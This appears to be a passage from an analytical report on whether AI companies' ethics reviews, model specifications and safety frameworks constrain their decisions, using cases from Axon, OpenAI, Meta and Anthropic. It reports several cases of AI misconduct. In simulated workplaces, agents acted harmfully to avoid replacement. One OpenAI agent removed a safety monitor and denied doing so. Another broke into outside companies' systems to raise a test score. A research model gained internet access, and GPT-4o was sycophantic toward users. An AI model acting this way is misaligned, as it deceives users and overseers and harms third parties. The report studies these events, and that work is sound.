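Smith told an interviewer that without the board, Axon might have gone ahead before it understood what could go wrong. Executives rarely admit this so directly, but the remark also made Axon look good when it had just won praise for its restraint. In August 2018, ten months before the report, Smith had already told investors that face recognition wasn't accurate enough for body cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*. Axon might have waited anyway, at least for a while. The board's main contribution may have been to turn Smith's comment to investors about the current technology into a public commitment that was more embarrassing to drop.

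Axon was also developing a drone armed with a Taser. The board spent more than a year on the project (The Markup, 2023) and considered a version for situations in which a police officer might otherwise fire a gun. According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the board voted 8 to 4 against even a narrow pilot study. Members knew Axon might proceed anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need.

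A few weeks later, on 2 June 2022, Axon announced a much larger plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places, along with live-streaming cameras that would use AI to watch for attacks. Nine days earlier, a gunman had killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The board had never considered the drone as a response to mass shootings, although Smith had proposed drones in schools in a 2019 book (Fortune, 2022).

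Before the announcement, board members pleaded with Axon to hold back. Nine of them resigned on 6 June, saying the company had bypassed its commitment to consult them. Since only eight members had voted against the Taser drone pilot, at least one of the nine must have supported it and apparently resigned because Axon had ignored the review process.

Smith then announced that Axon was "pausing work on this project", according to Futurism. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reports that he also said it was unfortunate that some members had left before Axon could address their technical questions.

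The board's vote had not stopped Axon, but its members' resignations probably helped to. Because Axon had committed to consulting the board, they could accuse it of breaking a specific promise, which is one way a text without legal force can matter. But a plan to put armed drones in schools might have caused enough outrage to stop the project without an ethics board. Axon also remained interested in drones after the pause. The Markup reported in 2023 that the company had bought a maker of military drones.

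The face-recognition commitment lasted longer, but in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list. Police1 reported that about 50 officers were wearing the cameras, that the watch list included 6,341 people, and that a separate list included 724 people with at least one serious criminal warrant. Officers would not learn of matches during their shifts, because staff would check the results for accuracy at the station.

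In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) wrote that Axon had paused in 2019 because facial recognition wasn't ready for responsible use. He called the trial early-stage field research, not a product launch. Barry Friedman, a former chair of Axon's ethics board, told the Associated Press that the company was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting (Daily Herald). Biometric Update reported that the trial also went ahead without the approval of Alberta's privacy commissioner.

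Whether Axon broke its word depends on which of the original reasons you consider. If the problem in 2019 was unreliable matching, better software is a reason to try again, and a trial in which officers don't see the results is a sensible way to measure accuracy. But the members who resigned had also warned Axon for years about real-time, persistent surveillance. More accurate matching doesn't address that objection and may make it stronger, because a camera that reliably identifies people will be more useful to police for tracking them.

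Axon also seems to have fewer technical reasons to keep face recognition out of its products. In October 2026 it announced a new body camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier generations, partly to run AI tools that don't exist yet (Axon, 2026). If the company adds face recognition, its promise not to do so "at this time" will have only delayed the technology.

Axon also followed some advice that got less attention. The resigning members said the board had persuaded it to withdraw a new tool for collecting data from social media and to support legislation on licence-plate readers. Withdrawing the tool is fairly good evidence of constraint, since Axon had already developed it. The members had a reason to stress their own influence, but they were writing to criticise the company, which makes their account more believable.

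### What ethics staff say about their influence

Interviews with staff can reveal cases that neither the company nor its critics publicised. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) conducted 25 interviews with employees, academics and consultants for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. Most interviewees worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, while four worked in machine learning without an ethics role. The researchers found that policy was decoupled from practice, as sociologists had described in other organisations.

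Product teams were usually friendly to ethics staff, but often less cooperative when a recommendation threatened a launch date. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. Most of the ethics staff could not order changes, so they had to rely on persuasion. They built relationships with sympathetic engineers, but these were disrupted by frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months.

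Ethics staff also struggled to compete with numerical targets. The same intern's job was to find evidence that an AI product's effects would cost the company more than slowing the product down would. This reversed the burden of proof in medical research, where developers have to show that a product is safe. The intern never saw strong enough evidence, so the company kept favouring features that increased use.

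Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. It isn't clear how this affected the results, since people with the worst experiences may have been unable to talk, or frustrated people may have been more eager to take part. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their own company.

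A few interviewees described, and generally liked, a stronger system in which every project begins with an impact assessment and a committee must approve sensitive ones. Others said reviews went better when they began at the design stage, but many teams asked for advice only after training the model.

Formal procedures don't guarantee that reviewers can influence a product. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight companies. One applied scientist, whose company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, joined a major project three months before launch and got the message, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

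The same scientist also described a compromise over a generative AI product. The ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive requests and answers because people might misuse them. The product team kept those capabilities, which it considered a selling point, but accepted more cautious recommendations about other parts of the system. Counting only vetoes would miss the changes the reviewers brought about in this product.

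The staff in this study had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. One participant's team had added a fairness measure to the system its company used to test new features, but the participant said that getting people to act on the results was a separate problem. Some participants saw their job as supplying good information and believed that product managers should make the final decision.

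Legal risk was the most effective argument. One participant said one lawyer citing a regulation could override any amount of executive disagreement. Participants also succeeded by presenting an ethical problem as a defect that would annoy customers, or by acting during a public crisis. A manager working on fairness saw "virtually no way" to get the work done if it would seriously hurt the product and there was no legal risk.

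These tactics make evidence harder to find. One of Ali's interviewees rarely used the words "ethics" or "fairness" with product teams, and instead offered to help them make a better product. Meeting notes might then mention only quality, even if a moral concern had prompted the change. An investigator who searched the notes for moral language would conclude too quickly that ethics had played no part.

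If product teams accept only the changes that lawyers or customers would have demanded anyway, the company's ethical principles aren't constraining those teams. The most informative cases are changes that reduced a moral risk but brought no obvious legal or commercial benefit. Ahlawat and colleagues report that these changes were the hardest to get. Principles may therefore influence which problems ethics staff look for more than which ones the company fixes.

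If ethics staff see product managers as the people who decide, product managers are worth asking too. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 of them and surveyed 303 people in product management and related jobs, such as product marketing. The research had funding from Google.

About 80% of the survey respondents said they had taken at least one step to use generative AI responsibly. Protecting private data was the most common, at 47%. Only 25% had audited an AI tool, and 14% had tested one by trying to make it misbehave. The rarer steps generally take more people and time, and interviewees said their promotions depended on shipping products.

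Respondents whose employers had written principles or policies reported more of every practice. The largest difference was in adversarial testing, which means trying to make a system misbehave. After the researchers adjusted for company size, industry and other working conditions, the odds that a respondent had done this testing were about 14 times higher if the employer had a policy on generative AI.

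If 5% of people without a policy did such testing, an odds ratio of 14 would imply that about 43% of people with one did, which is roughly nine times the share rather than 14. That would still be a very large difference, but the survey can't show that the policies caused it. A company that cares about safety may both write a policy and hire people to run the tests. Respondents also reported their own behaviour, and those who knew of a policy may have been more inclined to say they had followed it.

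In the interviews, product managers didn't regard themselves as gatekeepers. They thought they were upholding standards set by senior management, and some assumed that a specialist team had already dealt with the ethical questions. One said, in effect, that colleagues must have approved the tool because it had passed through so much bureaucracy. If ethics staff defer to product managers, who rely on executives or on the ethics staff, a product can launch without anyone having decided that it was acceptable. An investigator examining a launch should therefore ask who could have stopped it and whether that person knew they could.

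### Making money or publication depend on review

Two examples from academic AI research differ in what researchers lose if they ignore the review. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, described in a 2021 article by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, required researchers seeking grants from a large AI funding programme at the university to describe the harm their work might do to society and how they would reduce it. A panel of academics from several disciplines read these statements and could ask for further changes. Researchers received no money until they had completed the process.

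The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. In a follow-up survey, 58% of the researchers who responded said the process had influenced the design of their project. They were judging their own work and may have wanted to seem responsive, so the true effect could be smaller. But the review took place while they could still change their plans, and it covered effects on society that medical review boards generally don't consider.

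In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, tried something weaker. It required authors to add a statement about the broader impact of their work, but told them it would not reject a paper solely because of that statement. Authors had usually finished the research by the time they wrote the statement, so they could add a paragraph about possible misuse without changing the work. The following year the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist whose questions included whether authors had discussed negative effects on society.

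Stanford and NeurIPS asked researchers for similar reasoning, so the comparison suggests that timing and control over money matter more than how the question is worded. It isn't a controlled experiment, because the researchers and projects differed, and writing a NeurIPS statement may have led some authors to choose their next project more carefully. A company could copy the Stanford arrangement by withholding the computing budget for a large training run until reviewers finish. But executives who wanted the model could release the budget anyway, whereas Stanford's applicants had no control over the grants.

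### Who remains to do the work

A review process also needs people to run it, and OpenAI lost several of them in 2026. In February it disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which promoted the company's stated mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation and moved the team's few members to other jobs. In August it lost its head of ethics.

*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) covers the departure of David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's launches and had resigned by early October. Robinson blamed the company's "broken" culture, not a lack of rules. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. It had paused some training in August and September.

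Robinson's criticism carries particular weight because someone who writes safety reports sees both the written requirements and how colleagues treat them as a launch approaches. If Robinson is right, adding requirements to the Preparedness Framework won't help much unless managers also change what they reward. But this is one person's judgement, and employees who resign in protest are likely to be more critical than those who stay. The pauses are evidence in OpenAI's favor, since a company that never let safety concerns interfere with its schedule would presumably have kept training.

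A departure alone doesn't prove that the person's work has stopped. OpenAI may have given the same duties to someone more senior, or the Mission Alignment staff may have more influence inside product teams than they had outside them. The interviews with ethics staff give some reason to doubt either possibility, because many of those staff depended on personal relationships that a reorganisation can destroy. An investigator should find out who took over each duty, whether that person can delay a launch, and whether the next safety report reached executives before they chose a release date.

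## Tracing a model specification into training and launch

Ethics reviews and safety reports often come when a product is nearly finished. A model specification can take effect much earlier, because a company can train the model on it. If the training works, the model may follow the specification even if no executive feels bound by it. The evidence that specifications shape models is much stronger than the evidence that they bind the people who decide what to train and launch.

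### How the text enters training

OpenAI says changes to its Model Spec usually come from public feedback, problems that staff notice during development, changes in company policy, and new products or capabilities. The drafters try to write rules concrete enough for two readers to agree on whether an answer complies, and they add short examples of difficult cases. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer starts on the plan, while the non-compliant one first raises ethical questions about the business.

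A published rule has no effect on a model until staff turn it into training material. In December 2024 Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described one way to do this, called deliberative alignment. Suppose a policy forbids helping with forgery. The method then works roughly as follows:

1. Staff collect requests, some of them for forged documents, and give each one to a reasoning model along with the policy. The model reasons about how the policy applies and then answers.
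2. A second model, which also has the policy, grades the results, and staff discard the poor ones.
3. OpenAI trains the new model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers, but leaves out the policy itself, so the model has to learn to recall it.
4. The new model answers further requests, and a grader with access to the policy rewards answers that comply.

Anthropic's original method, constitutional AI, dates from 2022. A model criticised its own answers against a written principle and rewrote them, and Anthropic trained it on the revisions. In a second stage of training, a model judged which of two answers fitted a principle better, and these judgements supplied the rewards. Claude now produces training material from the constitution, including documents that help it learn the text and conversations in which the text might be relevant.

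Some independent evidence that Anthropic trains on such a text emerged by accident. In late 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, a user named Richard Weiss got the model to reproduce long passages of an unpublished document about its character. Amanda Askell confirmed that the document was real and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it. Anthropic published its new constitution in January 2026, after it had already used an earlier version to train Opus 4.5.

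A rule can still fail to shape the model's behaviour. It affects training only if someone has written requests and graders that cover it, and it competes with other rewards, such as users' ratings. OpenAI adds that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and behave differently in a new situation. The company also uses different techniques for different aspects of behaviour, so we can't assume that every sentence of the Model Spec has gone through the four steps above.

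### Experiments that change the text

Researchers can test directly whether a text shapes a model by training models on different texts and comparing them. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Sharan Maiya and colleagues wrote constitutions for 11 personalities, including humorous, caring and malevolent ones, and used a version of constitutional AI to train three openly available models on them. The models took on the different personalities, which held up better against users' attempts to break them than personalities set by an instruction at the start of a conversation.

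A specification can also change what a model learns from other training. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Chloe Li and colleagues first trained models on documents discussing a specification, then on examples of an assistant stating preferences about cheese. One specification attributed these preferences to pro-American values and another to a concern for affordability. Both models were trained on the same cheese examples, but the first came to express pro-American views on other subjects, while the second favoured affordability more generally.

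The researchers also tested the method in simulated workplaces where an AI agent could act harmfully to avoid being replaced or to protect its goals. Training one model on documents about a specification that covered such situations reduced the rate of harmful behaviour from 54% to 7%, while a version of deliberative alignment reduced it to 14%. Specifications that explained the values behind their rules worked better in new situations than those that gave only the rules.

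Anthropic reported a similar result in *Teaching Claude why* (2026). The company trained a model on examples of an assistant behaving well in situations much like those in a test of harmful conduct, and the rate of misbehaviour fell from 22% to 15%. When the company rewrote the same answers to include reasoning about values, the rate fell to 3%.

This is good evidence that written reasons can affect a model, and it supports Anthropic's argument for explaining rules to Claude. But Anthropic has an interest in the result and the tests were simulations, so some caution is sensible.

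### Audits of finished models

Even if a text can shape a model, the models on sale may not follow it closely. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audited 16 models from six developers. It used 118 statements taken from OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's 2023 constitution, and the published rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot that Google's DeepMind described in 2022. GPT-4.1 wrote prompts to test each statement, and the researchers kept 20 per statement, or 2,360 in all. Language models then judged whether each answer complied.

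For the main score, each company's own model judged compliance. Anthropic's model complied with Anthropic's text 82% of the time, OpenAI's with its Model Spec 76% of the time, and Google's with the Sparrow rules 64% of the time. These figures don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts to draw out both good and bad answers. Google's low score is also hard to interpret, since the company wrote the Sparrow rules for a different chatbot.

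A high score doesn't prove that the text caused the behaviour. Anthropic's models complied more overall with OpenAI's specification, though Anthropic presumably hadn't trained them on it. Most developers want a model that is honest and avoids helping criminals, so a model can satisfy many of a rival's rules by coincidence.

Unusual rules are more informative. The version of the Model Spec in the audit called for refusals of about one sentence, with a brief apology and no commentary. GPT models did well on this rule and most other models did badly, as we would expect if OpenAI had trained its models to follow it. But OpenAI's staff may have already preferred short refusals, and both trained the models and written the rule to match that preference.

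The wording of the rules caused some failures. One rule required models to prevent imminent harm but also to give only generic advice and disclaim expertise. Several models explained how to perform CPR, which could have saved the person's life, and the judges marked them down for it.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such defects systematically. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had models write requests that set two values against each other. For example, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats. They generated more than 410,000 requests and collected answers from 12 models. They scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and used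 the spread of the scores to measure disagreement.

They then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Three models from different companies judged each answer, which failed if a majority rated it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table gives results for random samples of 1,000 requests each.

| Requests sampled from | All five models passed | At least one failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|---|
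| The whole collection | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Those on which the 12 models disagreed strongly | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Those on which OpenAI's models disagreed strongly | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

All five models therefore failed together almost five times as often when OpenAI's models disagreed strongly as they did across the whole collection. In a finer comparison, the joint failure rate was 0.7% where OpenAI's models disagreed least and 9.7% where they disagreed most, more than 13 times as high.

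When five models give different answers to the same request, at least one should usually comply if the rules are clear. If all of them fail, the rules may be impossible to satisfy together. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of conflict in requests for information that could serve either research or harm. Answering risked breaking the safety rules, and refusing broke the rule to assume good intentions.

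The judges also disagreed with one another. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% as problematic, while OpenAI's o3 flagged 36%. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. Claude judged the course inaccurate because it left them out, but o3 found no false statements in it and passed it.

These results partly support Munn's complaint about vague principles, even for a long and detailed document. Where two rules conflict or reasonable readers interpret one differently, the text doesn't settle what the model should do, so whoever writes the graders decides. The models in both audits are now old and OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times, so some of these conflicts may no longer exist. But Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little independent guidance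 exists for writing these documents.

OpenAI also audits its own models. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe a set of 596 prompts testing 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. The results were:

| Model | Compliant answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
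| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The improvement since GPT-4o is too large to be chance, but part of it comes from OpenAI judging older models by rules it wrote after training them. GPT-5 Thinking had the highest score, but it was also the grader and may have favoured answers like its own. Its lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking is about 12 prompts, which could easily be chance. The prompts mostly cover simple everyday requests and leave out images and agents that act on a user's behalf.

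Guo and Wolfe don't give a score that a model must reach before OpenAI will launch it. They describe the adherence tests as a complement to the more detailed safety and capability evaluations that have long informed release decisions. Executives can learn from an adherence test how far a model departs from the specification without being obliged to act.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

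OpenAI made such a launch decision in April 2025. In February, its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* had introduced a version of the Model Spec that included a rule against sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with users against their interests. On 25 April, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

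*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May 2025, explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour answers that agree with the user. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

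Before the launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who had the new version in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI chose to launch based on these results despite the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

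*The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that the objections had been more specific. Employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too prone to prolonging conversations and validating users with excessive praise. But the company gave more weight to the trial's finding that users were more likely to come back to the new version each day.

Complaints spread quickly after the launch. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, 28 April. The rollback took about a day.

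The Model Spec did not constrain the decision to launch. Its rule against flattery was already in force and specific enough to forbid the behaviour, and people inside the company had noticed something wrong. But nobody had turned the rule into a launch test, and the testers could not stop the release. The rule may have mattered more afterwards, because OpenAI could hardly call the flattery a matter of taste when its own specification prohibited it. The public ridicule alone, though, would probably have been enough to make the company withdraw the update.

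OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and that problems such as deception, unreliability and personality could block a launch even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let some users try updates early, and announce even subtle changes. These rules address the failure well because they give a tester's objection some weight against a favourable metric.

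It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has followed them when it had reason not to. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in June 2025 the company withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more answers that raised content flags. Since the monitoring prompted the withdrawal, the case doesn't test the new promise. A better test would be an update that users liked and that scored well on the standard evaluations, but that OpenAI held back because testers thought it behaved badly.

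### Meta's internal chatbot standards

Staff may also apply rules that differ from anything the company has published. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. It defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behaviour when building and training the company's chatbots. It allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations, although it prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

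Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. The company confirmed the document was genuine. It removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them, and a spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies.

Internal records that New Mexico filed in a lawsuit against Meta, reported by Reuters in January 2026, indicate that child-safety staff objected in early 2024 to romantic chatbot companions for minors, and that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wanted looser restrictions than staff proposed. Reviewers could have missed a few bad examples in a document that long, but these records make a simple oversight less likely. Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively.

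Meta's standards may have had a stronger effect on daily work than OpenAI's rule against sycophancy had on the April launch. A contractor who would otherwise have marked a romantic reply to a child as unacceptable had written permission to accept it. But the standards probably did little to restrain senior executives if they had already decided on more permissive companions. In that case, the standards put that decision into practice in training and made it look carefully reviewed.

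Meta removed the passages after a reporter asked about them, although they had passed an internal ethics sign-off. By the end of that month the company had said it would train its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers, and in January 2026 it announced a pause in teenagers' access to its AI characters. Publicity and the threat of legal action explain these changes better than any written principle. An investigator should therefore ask for the instructions that graders and contractors use, and check whether they match the company's public specification.

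### Does the Model Spec lead or follow?

OpenAI aims to write the Model Spec up to three months ahead of its models. One can check whether it does by comparing the dates of revisions with the dates of related product changes. OpenAI records most of the revisions since September 2025.

| Subject | Change to the product or launch process | Change to the Model Spec | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
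| Agents that act online | ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Rules on scope and side effects, 12 September 2025 | Product, by about eight weeks |
| Safe partial help in place of flat refusals | GPT-5, August 2025 | New refusal style, 12 September 2025 | Product, by about five weeks |
| Users in distress | GPT-5 Instant update, 3 October 2025 | Guidance on delusions and mania, 27 October 2025 | Product, by about three weeks |
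| Use of past conversations | Expanded ChatGPT memory, April 2025 | Section on context, 29 October 2026 | Product, by 18 months |
| Sycophancy | New launch rules, May 2025 | Rule against it, February 2025 | Text, by about three months |
| Revenue | First advertisements in ChatGPT, February 2026 | Promise not to tune answers for revenue, 12 September 2025 | Text, by about five months |

In the first four rows, OpenAI updated the text at least partly to cover what it had already released. It acknowledged this for agents, explaining that it had added the principles after releasing ChatGPT Agent and doing related research. Staff may have trained the product on an internal draft, but outsiders could not have held OpenAI to an unpublished rule at the launch.

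The promise about revenue is the best example of the text shaping a later decision. When OpenAI announced its plans for advertisements, it said that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, consistent with the earlier promise. Breaking that promise would have been embarrassing, so the text may have made it harder to let advertisers influence answers. But the company might have made the same choice anyway to keep users' trust, or written the promise with advertisements already in mind.

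Some revisions don't fit either description. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under 18, which it said already reflected how it built products for teenagers. But the text also came before a change in practice, since OpenAI began rolling out a system to estimate users' ages a month later.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company said models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI is exploring new training methods to teach these values and that its models don't yet fully reflect the document.

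The new guidance on context is mostly a response to products that people already use. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) gives the example of a user who once told the model that she was pregnant. If she later asks for a draft message to colleagues, the model should not reveal the pregnancy. The rule is sensible, but ChatGPT could draw on old conversations long before the rule appeared in the Model Spec.

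The revision also added a section on human oversight, under which the model must not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that only a week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. OpenAI may have written the section because of that incident or others like it. Such a major revision was probably well under way before the disclosure, but OpenAI could have already known about the incident for some time.

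Since September 2025, the Model Spec had required agents to limit and disclose the side effects of their actions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, noticed that OpenAI had moved this safety rule from the "root" level, which nobody can override in a conversation, to the "user" level, where a user can explicitly waive it. At the same time, OpenAI added a root-level rule that a model must treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the model seems to be in a test.

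A company that sells agents has a commercial reason to let customers authorise more disruptive actions. It could also argue that people should be free to accept risks to their own files. Mowshowitz regretted the change, but he reported consulting Claude Opus and getting the answer that it made no practical difference. Comparing how OpenAI's agents handle side effects before and after the change would test that answer.

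Deleted rules offer another way to test whether the text affected models' behavior. In March 2026 OpenAI said an old instruction to show working on difficult calculations had become unnecessary because newer models learned to do this through reinforcement learning. In August it removed outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models. If a behavior survives without its rule, the rule was no longer needed to produce it. The October revision also dropped most of the detailed guidance on style and, according to Mowshowitz, the separate sections on loving humanity and being curious. He objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style. If OpenAI's next models are noticeably colder or less curious, that would be some evidence that those sections shaped the earlier ones.

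## Checking what a company does when a safety threshold is reached

The thresholds in safety frameworks are meant to define when executives must hold back a launch, which model specifications seldom do. The table lists six decisions that Anthropic and OpenAI made near such thresholds, or after safety incidents, between May 2025 and November 2026.

| Date | Decision | Reason the company gave | Did its framework require it? |
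|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic adds safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | It could not rule out help with weapons | Yes, after Anthropic relaxed one requirement |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts access to Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking ability | No |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training | A security breach | Unclear |
| September 2026 | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and adds safeguards | Hacking ability | Yes |
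| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses its most advanced training | A model gained internet access | Unclear |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays training its next model | A higher standard of safety | No |

### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

From October 2024, Anthropic's RSP required the company to make a case that each new model was well short of its danger thresholds. Without such a case, the model needed stronger safeguards, which Anthropic calls ASL-3. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 when it launched the model on 22 May 2025. It could no longer rule out that the model could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, although it had not established that the model could do so.

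Much of the new protection came from classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers for signs of such help. They cost money to run. In research published earlier that year, Anthropic found that one version increased the computing its model needed by about 24%.

The dates suggest the policy constrained this decision. Anthropic published its plans for the safeguards in October 2024, seven months before the launch, and said teams were already building them. No American law required the filters, and few customers would ask for software that sometimes refuses a biologist's legitimate question. Anthropic's concern for its reputation could explain more of the decision than either law or customer demand. OpenAI introduced similar safeguards for biology two months after that launch, but it also had a framework that called for them, so we can't tell from the comparison what a developer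 without one would have done.

ASL-3 also required Anthropic to protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that someone would need to run a copy. On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed this requirement. The company had been exempt only from stopping "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and it extended the exemption to all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a government had recruited them.

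Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen if someone found a general way around the filters than if someone stole the weights, and that few employees could steal them. The argument has some force, but a single employee could also give large numbers of people an unguarded model by putting the weights online.

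The argument for the change also did not depend on anything new, so Anthropic could have made the change in its previous revision, on 31 March. The approaching launch probably prompted it. Staff may have noticed the difficulty only when they had to confirm that Opus 4 complied. If Anthropic could not have met the old wording, it changed the requirement instead of delaying the launch, and the original rule on insiders did not constrain the release.

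### Precautions the policy did not require

The policy also had a threshold for models that could automate AI research. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5. The threshold seems to have influenced Anthropic before it formally applied, although writing a report is a much smaller sacrifice than postponing a model.

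Anthropic gave up more in April 2026, when it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could use the model's hacking capabilities to find and fix flaws in their own software. Releasing it generally would presumably have brought in more revenue.

The RSP did not require this restriction. The July 2026 version has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one for automated research. None covers hacking, and the policy's changelog lists no hacking threshold added or removed after the February rewrite. On 2 April, days before announcing the restriction, Anthropic revised the policy to clarify that it remained free to take measures such as pausing development even when the policy did not require them.

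Anthropic had other reasons to hold the model back. If criminals had used Mythos to attack hospitals, the company could have faced lawsuits and a public outcry. It may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Or its leaders may simply have thought a general release was wrong.

If a company sometimes makes a large sacrifice when no rule requires it, as in the Mythos case, then its caution when a rule does apply is weaker evidence that the rule changed its decision.

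### OpenAI's pauses and the Critical rating

In mid-2026 an OpenAI agent trying to raise its score on a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on 30 July that chief executive Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Axios also reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards to shape a model's behaviour. Astra's Critical rating came two weeks later.

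Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if a model reached the Critical level in hacking, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The breach explains the August pause better than this rule does. Altman was already blaming the breach for a pause a month before OpenAI announced the rating, and almost any company would want to stop and find out why its software had attacked two other firms. The pause also covered only some of the training.

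There is stronger evidence that the framework influenced the safeguards on Astra. OpenAI's description of what Astra could do closely matches the April 2025 definition of Critical, so the company apparently didn't raise the threshold to avoid its highest rating, though it could have done so while rewriting the document as Astra approached that threshold. If OpenAI had wanted only a respectable justification for launching, it could have chosen an easier standard.

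The rewrite could still have weakened the framework by changing what a Critical rating requires, especially if staff chose the new requirements after learning which safeguards would be ready by September.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a more extensive pause. After a research model gained limited internet access, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Eleven days without that work is a considerable sacrifice for a company competing closely with Anthropic and Google. But the pause again followed an incident, and OpenAI had practical reasons to stop, because a model that escapes its test environment can do damage for which the company is responsible.

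After the September pause, OpenAI began running frontier training without live internet access and set up a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. These new rules could not have caused the pause, but they may constrain the next decision.

In early September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. If a company pauses without stating in advance what must improve, outsiders can't tell whether it resumed because it had solved the problem or because waiting had become too expensive.

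### Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

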